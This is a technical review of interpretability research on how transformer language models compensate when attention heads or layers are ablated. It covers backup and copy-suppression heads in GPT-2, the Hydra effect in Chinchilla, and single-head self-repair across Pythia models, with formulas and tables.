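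MAPS cannot predict this difference because $M$ leaves out the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. Elhelo and Geva suggest extending the method to these matrices, but that might not be enough to identify the backups. Attention also depends on what earlier components write to the residual stream, which changes when the name movers are ablated. Position in the model rules out some candidates. Head 8.11 comes before all three name movers, so it cannot respond to their ablation, however well it copies names.

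### GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. As in the small model, only a few heads had much direct influence on the logits, but some of them did not attend to the two names in the expected way.

Merullo and colleagues later traced the full circuit in the larger model and found the same route, from duplicate-token and induction heads through inhibition heads to heads that copy the remaining name. They call the copying heads mover heads and found many of them in the final third of the model. The main difference is that the negative heads in GPT-2 small work against the correct name, while the larger model's negative head, 19.1, works against the wrong one and so helps. The larger model preferred the correct name in all 1,000 of their sentences.

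Many of the mover heads are not specific to names. Two of the most important, 15.14 and 16.15, also copy colours in the coloured-objects task, where they account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues count 25 of 32 heads as shared between the circuits for the two tasks.

These results show that the name-moving circuit is not unique to GPT-2 small, but they are much weaker evidence that GPT-2 medium has backups. Merullo and colleagues write that all the components of the original circuit are active in GPT-2 medium. However, they traced the circuit by path patching with every head in place, and in GPT-2 small the same procedure had identified the three name movers but given little sign of the backups.

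Based on the weights, MAPS classified all of Merullo and colleagues' mover heads in GPT-2 medium as name copiers, along with 31 other heads that are candidate backups. Some of these candidates may take over when the mover heads are ablated, and others may be like 8.11 and copy names only in quite different contexts. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ablate the mover heads together and repeat the path patching in the ablated model, as in the experiment that exposed the backups in GPT-2 small.

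## Heads that suppress a predicted word, and what happens when the prediction is removed

Wang and colleagues could not explain why heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small push less strongly against the correct name after the name movers are ablated. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying what 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They call 10.7 and 11.10 negative heads because both mainly make the model less confident in particular tokens. Earlier components have already predicted these tokens, so if an ablation removes the prediction, the heads have less to suppress.

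### Copy suppression

Given "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small without head 10.7 predicts "love" again. The intact model avoids this in three steps:

1. Components before layer 10 predict a token that has already occurred in the text, here "love".
2. At the last position, head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", so that "war" can come out ahead.

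McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In another of their examples, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier components predict "Adobe", but the text continues with "passwords".

To find out how typical such cases are, they mean-ablated the head on web text and looked at the 5% of predictions where it had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions, one for each step: a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before layer 10, was one of the two tokens that 10.7 attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They got the intermediate predictions from the logit lens, which multiplies an unfinished residual stream by the unembedding matrix as if it had come from the last layer.

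The token the head suppresses most is sometimes closely related to the one it attends to. For example, after attending to "prisons", it suppressed "prison" the most.

The weights provide separate evidence for the second and third steps. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues computed the logits that 10.7 would add if it attended only to that token, using the same kind of matrix product as MAPS. In 84.70% of cases, the attended token was among the ten that the head would suppress most. Many of the exceptions were words such as "of" and "the", which don't become more likely after appearing once. The result held fairly well on real text, where tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

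For the attention step, they computed a score for every pair of tokens,

$$s_{ij} = u_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, e_j$$

where $u_i$ is the unembedding vector of token $i$, standing for a prediction of that token, $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ after the first MLP layer, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If the head looks for whatever the model is predicting, each $u_i$ should score highest with its own token. It did for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

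GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that only matched similar vectors might also have passed this test. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced $u_i$ with $e_i$, which represents a token the model has read. The match became much weaker, so the head seems to respond specifically to predictions.

### What the 76.9% measures

Both of these percentages count vocabulary tokens in an idealized setting, where the query contains only one prediction and the key only one token. To measure how much of the head's behaviour on real text is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly there, and replaced the rest with averages. Of the output they kept, they then retained only the part that directly lowers the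 logit of the attended token.

They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If $K_{\text{partial}}$ is the average divergence after this restricted ablation and $K_{\text{full}}$ the average after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{K_{\text{partial}}}{K_{\text{full}}} = 76.9\%$$

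Copy suppression alone reproduces 76.9% of the head's direct influence on the output probabilities, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where ablating the head matters most. The 76.9% figure is not the share of texts in which the head suppresses copies, and it does not measure self-repair.

The 76.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because each of the two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though head 10.7 still scored highest. The share also falls to 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on each token instead of by KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues suggest this is partly because KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable.

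The restricted ablation selects which tokens the head may use but leaves its attention to them unchanged. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered just 25% of the head's effect, less than the restricted ablation did. Including related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token, raised this to 61%. The head's query apparently contains more than a list of predicted tokens.

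### Why a model would learn to do this

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why models have negative heads. The heads might reduce overconfidence, since raising an already high probability lowers the loss only slightly when the model is right but increases it a lot when the model is wrong. Removing head 10.7's direct effect does turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. The heads might instead correct crude copying by earlier layers. Or they might offset a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which pushes the model towards repeating the current token. This last reason cannot fully explain copy suppression, because they also found a weaker form of it in Pythia models, which have separate matrices. Those models were also trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't require dropout.

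If suppression corrects crude copying, copying should appear first in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order in three Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name, "John". At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model chooses correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. Some heads already copy the repeated name at this stage, and replacing their outputs with averages raises the logit difference by 0.804. The head that suppresses that name in the finished model gives under 1% of its attention to the second "John" at this stage, but 85% a thousand training steps later. Transplanting that head's final parameters into the early model closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models.

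The order fits the crude-copying explanation but doesn't prove it. As Dahiya and Blondin point out, the training data might determine the order independently. Testing this would require changing how copying develops during training and seeing whether suppression changes with it.

The suppressing heads in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name on this task, whereas heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the correct one, so suppression doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. Campregher, in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies*, reaches a similar conclusion about heads that favour a learned fact over a contradictory statement in the text. These heads suppress copying in general, and strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

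### Ablating the name movers

On the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, which causes the negative heads to attend to "Mary" and reduce its logit. To test whether the name movers' output causes this attention, McDougall and colleagues replaced it with the name movers' output on sentences with three unrelated names, changing only what the negative heads receive. The negative heads then attended to "Mary" hardly more than to the first "John", with an average difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

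This may also explain why head 10.7 helped slightly in the original ablation. A head that only lowers the logits of names can still raise the logit difference if it lowers "John" more than "Mary", and "John" occurs twice in the sentence.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each component contributes to the repair. Let $x_c$ be what component $c$ adds directly to the logit difference in the intact model, $y_c$ what it adds once the name movers are ablated, and $C$ the set of components that come after the name movers. The share of component $c$ is

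$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C} (y_i - x_i)}$$

Suppose a negative head's contribution changes from −1.2 to −0.4, a backup head's from 0.1 to 0.9, and the combined contribution of everything else from 0.5 to 0.9. The changes add up to 2.0, so the negative head and the backup head each account for 40% of the repair, even though the negative head still suppresses the correct name.

In GPT-2 small, the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the net change in later components. This figure does not measure what fraction of the name movers' own contribution the model recovered. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 39% to copy suppression, because the name movers control where the negative heads attend.

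This part of the repair is erasure ending, as in the toy erasure circuit, so it gives the model no second way of producing "Mary". Joint ablation supports this reading. Erramilli measured the change in logit difference for each combination of the three name movers and the two negative heads, using mean ablation:

| Ablated | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Name movers | −0.304 |
| Negative heads | +2.270 |
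| Both | +0.136 |

Removing the negative heads raises the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers are present, but by only 0.44 when they are already gone. If the negative heads had become a backup source of "Mary", removing them in the second case would have lowered the logit difference. The small increase may have occurred because the backup heads were now writing "Mary" and the negative heads were suppressing it.

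The interaction between the name movers and the negative heads is therefore 1.83, compared with 1.08 between the name movers and the eight backups. This is consistent with the 39% figure, because McDougall and colleagues add up changes in what each component writes, while an interaction also includes everything later components do in response to the ablations.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 lowers a prediction, less of it remains in the residual stream and 11.10 suppresses it less, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. McDougall and colleagues tested this by removing 10.7's output from the inputs of later components while keeping its direct contribution to the logits. With both heads suppressing the same prediction, the loss rose about twice as much as it did when 11.10 still received 10.7's output. But the connection between the heads made little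 difference to the KL divergence, which surprised the researchers. Because of this compensation, the ablation score of 10.7 understates how strongly it suppresses predictions.

### The signal that backup heads read

Backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way. McDougall and colleagues summarize the contrast as follows, for a name that the name movers are copying:

| | Attention to the name while the name movers copy it | Effect of attending to it |
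|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | more | lowers its logit |
| Backup heads | less | raises its logit |

Either response raises the logit difference when the name movers are gone, but only the backup heads add new support for "Mary". Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after they ablated the name movers. When they froze the backups at their intact outputs, with the name movers still ablated, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the backups' 1.11 gain, so other components must have made up some of the loss. Head 11.10 may be one of them, since it would have had less of "Mary" to suppress.

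The previous evidence that something normally holds the backups back came from an experiment that skipped whole layers, so it could not single out the name movers. McDougall and colleagues looked for a direct link in the weights. They replaced the prediction in the earlier score with what a name mover writes when it attends to name $i$:

$$b_{ij} = (W_{OV}\, e_i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, e_j$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the product of the name mover's value and output matrices, and $W_{QK}$ belongs to the later head. For each of 141 names $j$, they ranked the scores for every copied name $i$ and recorded the rank of the matching name ($i = j$). It tended to rank near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads. So when a name mover's output enters a backup head's query, it should make the head attend less to the name just copied.

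A negative head detects that the model is already predicting "Mary", but most backup heads do not seem to do this by reading the direction of Mary's unembedding vector. That direction was a natural candidate because a component raises Mary's logit by writing along it. McDougall and colleagues removed it from the outputs of the name movers and of 10.7, and fed the result only into the queries of later heads, keeping the normalization factor fixed. If backup heads relied on the direction, they should have responded roughly as they do when the name movers are ablated, but most barely changed.

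In a second test with the same result, McDougall and colleagues added increasing amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the stream from which a later head computes its query. The negative heads attended more and more to "Mary", even when they added only the part of the output along Mary's unembedding. Adding that part alone did not produce the expected drop in the backup heads' attention, so the rest of the name movers' output must contain most of what suppresses the backup heads.

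The negative heads also depend on more than this direction. When McDougall and colleagues broke down head 10.7's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John", the largest contributions came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but the part of their output outside Mary's unembedding direction mattered slightly more than the part along it. The name movers therefore drive the negative heads' share of the repair, but the simplest version of copy suppression, in which a head responds only to how strongly the model predicts a token, is incomplete.

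McDougall and colleagues do not know what the rest of the signal represents. It could encode something about the name that its unembedding vector leaves out, or something that isn't specific to the name, such as the fact that a copying head has already acted.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that could narrow this down. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's combined query and key matrix into 64 pairs of directions, and found that on this task a head's attention score usually comes from 20 or fewer pairs, often just two or three. Comparing the pairs that matter for a backup head before and after ablating the name movers would show which directions carry the signal, though someone would still have to work out what those directions encode. Franco and Crovella also analyse a head only where it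 puts more than half of its attention on a single token, which could exclude some backup heads in the intact model.

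## The Hydra effect: ablating whole attention layers

The backup and negative heads described so far were found mostly in one small model on one artificial task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for compensation during factual recall in a model with more than fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They ablated whole layers instead of single heads. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one sometimes contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit in a footnote that the name isn't quite accurate, because sometimes only one head becomes more important and the model still does worse on average.

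### The experiment

The model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family. DeepMind trained it without dropout, so compensation doesn't require dropout, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had guessed from GPT-2 small. The prompts are factual statements that stop just before the answer, such as one about the baseball player Honus Wagner that ends with "professionally plays the sport of". McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 of these and say they came from Counterfact, a dataset for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues count 1,209 records in Known-Facts, a related list of true statements, so the prompts may have come from there instead. Both datasets pair a subject with a relation, so the source probably makes little difference to the results.

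All the measurements in this experiment concern the last position in the prompt and the token that the intact model ranks highest there. $D$ and $T$ therefore refer to the logit of that token, which is usually the correct answer.

For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output from each of 15 other prompts, then averaged the effects. This resampling ensures that every replacement is a real output of that layer. Mean ablation would average the 15 outputs and run the model once, giving later layers a blend that the ablated layer may never produce. Individual resampled outputs gave noisy results, but on average they brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero.

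Ablating only the last position leaves the earlier positions intact, so a later attention layer can still retrieve anything the model has already computed about Honus Wagner at the position of his name. A backup needs a route from the input that avoids the ablated output, and the experiment leaves this kind of route open.

### Direct and total effects disagree

Contrary to the usual expectation, McGrath and colleagues found that $D$ was larger than $T$ on most prompts and in most layers, and that the two were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

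The poor correlation between $T$ and $D$ is weaker evidence of compensation than the fact that $D$ exceeds $T$ at some layers. Early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect, so the two measures would correlate poorly even in a model with no self-repair. But this difference would make $T$ larger than $D$, so it can't explain the layers where $D$ is larger.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a similar gap in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Several of them also worked on the Hydra paper. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and picked out the 45 heads and MLP layers with the largest direct effects on the letter of the correct answer. These components' total effects were only loosely related to their direct effects, and the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.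 They suspected that later parts of the model weaken predictions that are too strong, but did not test this. They also noted that the gap could be an artefact of mixing activations from two prompts, or of holding the normalization factor fixed when computing $D$.

### Which layers respond

To find out what accounted for the missing effect, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every layer in the intact model, ablated one layer, and measured them all again.

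In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers' contributions barely changed. Many MLP layers lower the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues conclude from such cases that the layers are "relatively loosely coupled", meaning that an ablation affects only a few later layers. However, they measured only effects on one logit, so they would have counted a later layer as unchanged if its output changed in some other way. They also couldn't tell whether layer 20 restored only the lost logit or also other information that layer 18 would have provided.

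Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used a broader test in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the whole output vector of each later layer changed on ten maths problems. Later layers changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, even though the second-half layers mattered about as much for the prediction. So the layers seem to be loosely coupled only in the second half of the model.

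This is consistent with strong compensation in late layers. A layer's output in this model has thousands of dimensions, and a token's logit depends on only one direction in that space. The output can change by a small percentage overall and still change a lot along that direction.

### Measuring the compensation

Examples like layer 18 are, as McGrath and colleagues put it, largely anecdotal. To quantify the response over all layers and prompts, they defined the compensatory effect as the total change in the direct effects of later layers. For an ablation of attention layer $k$, it is

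$$C = \sum_{l>k} \Delta D(a^l) + \sum_{l \geq k} \Delta D(m^l)$$

where $\Delta D$ is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect in the intact model. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP part of a layer comes after its attention part, so it can respond to an ablation in the same layer. With $\sigma$ held fixed, $C$ is the self-repair, $R$.

For each ablated layer, they then fitted a straight line through the 1,209 prompts:

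$$C \approx sD + c$$

The slope, $s$, is how much the compensation grows, on average, when the ablated layer's direct effect is one logit larger. The share of variance explained measures how closely the prompts follow the fitted line. If later layers always made up for exactly a tenth of the loss, the slope would be 0.1, but the line would explain 100% of the variance. If they made up for the whole loss on average, but for far more than the loss on some prompts and far less on others, the slope could be 1 and the line would explain little of the variance.

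The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The slope, not the variance explained, measures how much of the loss the model recovered, and it was below one for every layer past layer 13. McGrath and colleagues estimate that compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where it was strongest. If one of these layers adds 2.0 to the top token's logit, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 0.6.

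The line fitted poorly for the early and last layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect for later layers to compensate for, so a slope fitted there means little. The last layers have few or no later layers that could compensate.

Compensation can follow $D$ closely even when $T$ and $D$ are poorly correlated. If compensation cancels most of $D$, then $T$ is a small remainder, and modest irregularities in the compensation make up much of it. Suppose the line relating compensation to $D$ has a slope of 0.7. The correlation between $D$ and $T$ is about 0.82 if the line explains 92% of the variance in compensation, but only about 0.39 if it explains half. The correlation would be 1 if there were no compensation and nothing else depended on the layer.

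### Attention layers that add more and MLP layers that subtract less

The compensatory effect is the sum of the attention layers' response and the MLP layers' response, and the balance between them shifts with the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, later attention layers contributed more. By layer 22, the MLP response was much more closely related to the lost direct effect than the attention response was. At layer 23, almost the whole response came from the MLP layers.

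Part of the reason may be where the compensating attention layers are. In the examples shown, attention layer 20 made up for the loss, and it can't respond to an ablation in layer 22 or 23, which come after it.

This changes what the 92% figure means. McGrath and colleagues attribute it to the Hydra effect, which they define as a later attention layer taking over, but that hardly happens at layer 23. There they mostly measured MLP layers that had been cancelling part of the prediction and cancelled less of it once the prediction was weaker. In the toy erasure circuit, this kind of response gives the model no second way to reach the answer.

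The 70% figure has a similar problem. Under the linear rule used for the toy circuits, the slope estimates $e$, how strongly the later layers oppose the ablated one, but gives no information about $b$, how much those later layers could supply by themselves.

The attention and MLP shares of the response may not separate backup from erasure, because the attention share may include erasure too. If a later attention layer contains a negative head like those in GPT-2 small, the layer's total contribution rises when that head has less to suppress. At the level of whole layers, this looks the same as a backup head becoming active. Layer 20 in the Chinchilla model could contain either kind of head, or both. Ablating layers 18 and 20 together would help distinguish these possibilities, but McGrath and colleagues left experiments with multiple ablations to later work.

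The Chinchilla experiment also did not test whether any disturbance of the same size would trigger the same response. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) includes that control for a vision model and finds that compensation in that model depends on what the ablated block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. Nobody seems to have repeated the Chinchilla experiment with such a control.

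### Erasure by MLP layers in other models

Several later papers report that the last layers of other language models make the right answer less likely, though few test whether this produces compensation.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, asked models for the capitals of countries and the developers of products. In the GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B, the final layer lowered the probability of the correct answer in two ways. Its attention heads added support for frequent tokens such as "and", and its MLP layer moved the residual stream towards an average token, weighted by token frequency. Blocking both in GPT-2 small raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. Lv and colleagues think the final layer does this to avoid overconfidence.

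This supports the claim that late MLP layers lower the top prediction's logit, but it is weaker evidence that they compensate for ablations. An MLP layer that subtracts the same amount regardless of the earlier layers' output lowers the logit equally before and after an ablation, so it contributes nothing to $C$. Lv and colleagues removed the intercept of a regression of the MLP output on the attention heads' outputs, which is the part of the MLP output least likely to vary with theirs.

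Late suppression also occurs outside factual recall, and it can do harm instead of usefully correcting overconfidence. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models asked to count characters often had the correct count available in their middle layers but lost it near the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two MLP layers took about 4% and 8% of the probability away from the correct count, and the final attention heads took another 9%.

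A component can lower the top logit without specifically targeting the top prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions of single neurons and attention channels in 18 models. In the median model, the contributions that lowered the predicted token's logit totalled seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin argues that most of these negative contributions come from general upkeep of the residual stream. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, about three quarters of what each layer added was a fixed linear function of the stream it received.

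An MLP layer that always subtracts a fixed fraction of whatever is in the stream may be enough to produce what McGrath and colleagues saw. It would subtract less of the top prediction when an ablation has weakened that prediction, and the response would be roughly linear, as it was in their data. The layer wouldn't need to detect what the model is predicting. Whether or not it does, the finding makes it harder to work out what MLP neurons represent. McGrath and colleagues warn that neurons in these layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, since they respond to what the model has computed so far.

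Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found cancellation between neighbouring layers in five of seven families of open models. They compared the output vectors of consecutive layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The average was about −0.2, and MLP layers did most of the cancelling. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show the pattern.

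In the same work, Patrawala and colleagues tested how a layer responds when the previous layer's output changes. They scaled that output up and down in the next layer's input and found that the next layer's opposition to it grew nearly linearly with its strength. When they removed it completely, the next layer's output pointed slightly in the direction of the removed output, supplying some of what was missing. This resembles the mixture of eraser and backup that the linear rule allows. They link the result to the Hydra effect but warn that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

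The two effects can't be quite the same, because they occur at different depths. The cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues describe is strongest in the first two thirds of a model and mainly affects the next layer. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly oppose what is already in the residual stream, while those in the second half mostly reinforce it. The erasing MLP layers in the Chinchilla model come late. These results are compatible, because a late layer could reinforce most of the stream and still lower the logit of the top token, but the early cancellation is not direct evidence for late erasure.

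### How far the results extend

The measurements of the compensatory effect come from one model and one type of task. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) studied other models, GPT-2 and Pythia, by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in some models, the last. But the study measured only the effect on the final prediction. A deleted layer may have mattered little because other layers compensated for it or because it contributed little in the first place. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the layer's direct effect as well.

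Ablating a whole attention layer is also a coarse intervention, because the layer combines heads that may do unrelated or even opposing things. It disturbs the model more than the ablations researchers usually make when they study a circuit. McGrath and colleagues list as open questions whether the same heads compensate across different prompts and what those heads respond to. Rushing and Nanda later suspected that the weak relation between direct and total effects came from ablating too much at once, so they tested single heads.

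Tracking only the top token's logit misses changes in the logits of competing tokens. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of "baseball" by 0.6 and raises the logit of "football" by 2. The compensatory effect for "baseball" might look strong, yet the model could now give the wrong answer. A 70% recovery in one logit therefore does not imply a 70% recovery in accuracy.

### What this does to rankings

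McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking parts of a model by total effect misrepresents the intact model. The size of the distortion depends on how evenly the model compensates. If later layers always restored exactly 70% of the loss, every ablation score would be 30% of the direct effect, and the ranking would match the ranking by direct effect. But suppose one layer adds 2.0 to the logit and later layers restore 80% of it, while another adds 1.0 and they restore 30%. The ablation scores are 0.4 and 0.7, so the layer with half the direct effect ranks first.

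"The Hydra Effect" warns that compensation can confound ablation, but argues that it is usually incomplete, so automated ablation still has some signal to work with. This is a reasonable defence of using ablation to find components that matter, at least if the threshold is low and the measurements are precise enough to detect a reduced effect. It is a weaker defence of using ablation scores to rank those components.

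In the regression, a layer receives more compensation, in logits, on prompts where it contributes more. Because the slope is below one, the loss that remains after compensation also grows, on average, with the layer's contribution. "The Hydra Effect" also suggests that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, but the regression doesn't show this.

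## Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on a chosen task. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied so much from token to token that $D$ still predicted $T$ poorly for many heads.

### One head at a time on a million tokens

The main experiment uses Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and a million tokens from the Pile, the large text collection that served as its training data. For each token, Rushing and Nanda did the following:

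1. They ran the intact model and recorded the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text, along with each head's direct effect on that logit.
2. They replaced one head's output with its output on different text from the Pile and let the rest of the model respond.
3. They recorded the logit of the same token again, and repeated this for every head.

Rushing and Nanda made similar measurements on other models, including GPT-2 small and medium, smaller Pythia models and Llama-7B, in some cases with fewer tokens. They tracked the true next token, even where the model gave it a low probability. The Chinchilla experiment by McGrath and colleagues used a slightly different target, the token that the intact model ranked highest.

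In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. So $D = 0.5$, $T = 0.2$ and $R = 0.3$, and changes elsewhere made up for 60% of the loss. This calculation assumes the replacement output adds nothing to the logit. If it added 0.05, the ablation would have removed only 0.45, and $R$ would be 0.25. Rushing and Nanda accept this approximation in many of their plots.

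A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. For most comparisons between heads, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. This makes it more likely that they measured compensation for something the head does, rather than noise. But the results may not apply to the other 98% of tokens. Where one head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably support it too, so the model may have unusually many ways to reach the answer on the selected tokens.

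The filter also makes the sign of $R$ easier to interpret, because the same sign can mean different things depending on $D$:

| $D$ | $T$ | $R$ | Response of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | makes up for part of the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | makes up for more than the loss |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | makes the loss worse (breakage) |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | makes up for the loss of a head that lowered the logit |

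In the last row, removing the head should raise the logit by 0.5, but the logit rises by only 0.2. The rest of the model has therefore offset most of the change, even though $R$ is negative. The average of $R$ over all tokens could therefore be close to zero even if the model offsets both increases and decreases in the logit when the head is removed.

### Incomplete on average and erratic on single tokens

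Averaged over the million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B had a total effect smaller than their direct effect. This was true even of heads in the last layer. Pythia models compute a layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no attention or MLP layer can respond when a last-layer head is ablated, and only the final normalization can compensate.

Many late heads in the other models also showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing one of these heads still noticeably lowered the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, since a search for a circuit should usually still find an important head.

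The amount of self-repair differed widely between heads, even within one layer. Rushing and Nanda therefore rule out any simple rule, such as one in which the model restores 70% of every late head's direct effect.

Self-repair varied even more between tokens. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M by hand and plotted direct effect against change in logit for 5,000 tokens. Two of them, L22H11 (head 11 in layer 22, counting from zero) and L20H6, showed self-repair on average, but on single tokens it could be much smaller or much larger than the direct effect. Where it was larger, the correct token's logit went up when they removed the head. They describe this as an improvement in the model's performance, which will often be right, though a wrong token's logit could have risen even more.

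L20H14 has a significant direct effect, but its $D$ and $T$ had no clear correlation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate for this head almost completely, but the missing correlation alone doesn't establish this. Since $R = D - T$, a total effect that doesn't vary with $D$ means only that $R$ grows by as much as $D$ does. $T$ could still be 0.3 on every token, and compensation is nearly complete only if $T$ is close to zero.

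Some of the scatter may come from the method. Rushing and Nanda describe replacing a head's output with its output on one other text, whereas McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a replacement from another text changes the head's signal by an amount the researcher doesn't control. Suppose later components always restore exactly 60% of what an ablation removes, and the head adds 0.5 to the logit. A neutral replacement removes 0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.2. A replacement that lowers the logit by 0.3 removes 0.8 and leaves a loss of 0.32. On a plot of the head's original direct effect against the change in logit, the two ablations would look like different amounts of self-repair.

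Ahmad and colleagues dispute the conclusion that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. Their evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four models and from the name task in GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show that one rule would explain the variation in self-repair on ordinary text.

Further training can also change the amount of self-repair for a head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies Rushing and Nanda's measure to name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small while fine-tuning the model on the name task. Self-repair for that head grew roughly linearly at first and then changed abruptly.

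### Why a percentage is hard to give

The ratio $R/D$ is an unstable summary of self-repair because $D$ is close to zero on most tokens. Suppose $D = 0.5$ and $R = 0.3$ on one token, a ratio of 60%, and $D = 0.01$ and $R = 0.1$ on another, a ratio of 1,000%. The average of the two ratios is 530%, although the model restored 0.4 out of a total of 0.51, or 78%. If $D$ had been −0.01 on the second token, the same $R$ would have given a ratio of −1,000%.

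Rushing and Nanda found that averages of this kind were too extreme to interpret. When they estimated how much of a head's direct effect normalization restores, they used only the top 2% of tokens and clipped the values to between 0% and 100%. Clipping keeps single tokens from dominating the average, but it also introduces a bias. For example, values of −100% and 100% average to 0% before clipping and 50% after. Clipping also makes the average ambiguous, since, as Rushing and Nanda note, an average of 30% could partly mean that the response exceeds the direct effect on 30% of tokens.

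Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, average $D$ and $R$ over all prompts before dividing, which gives 78% in the example above. A ratio of averages is much more stable, but it doesn't measure the spread between tokens. Gong and colleagues avoid the problem when searching for backups by ranking heads on the difference between two ablation effects instead of the ratio.

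### Smaller and larger models

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes but did not establish whether it grows or shrinks with size. Gupta and colleagues tested this on six Pythia models, but they ablated groups of heads and used only sentences like the one about Mary and John. In each model they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to remove roughly 0.8 from the logit difference. The last column below is average self-repair divided by average direct effect, calculated from their results.

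| Model | $D$ | $T$ | $R/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

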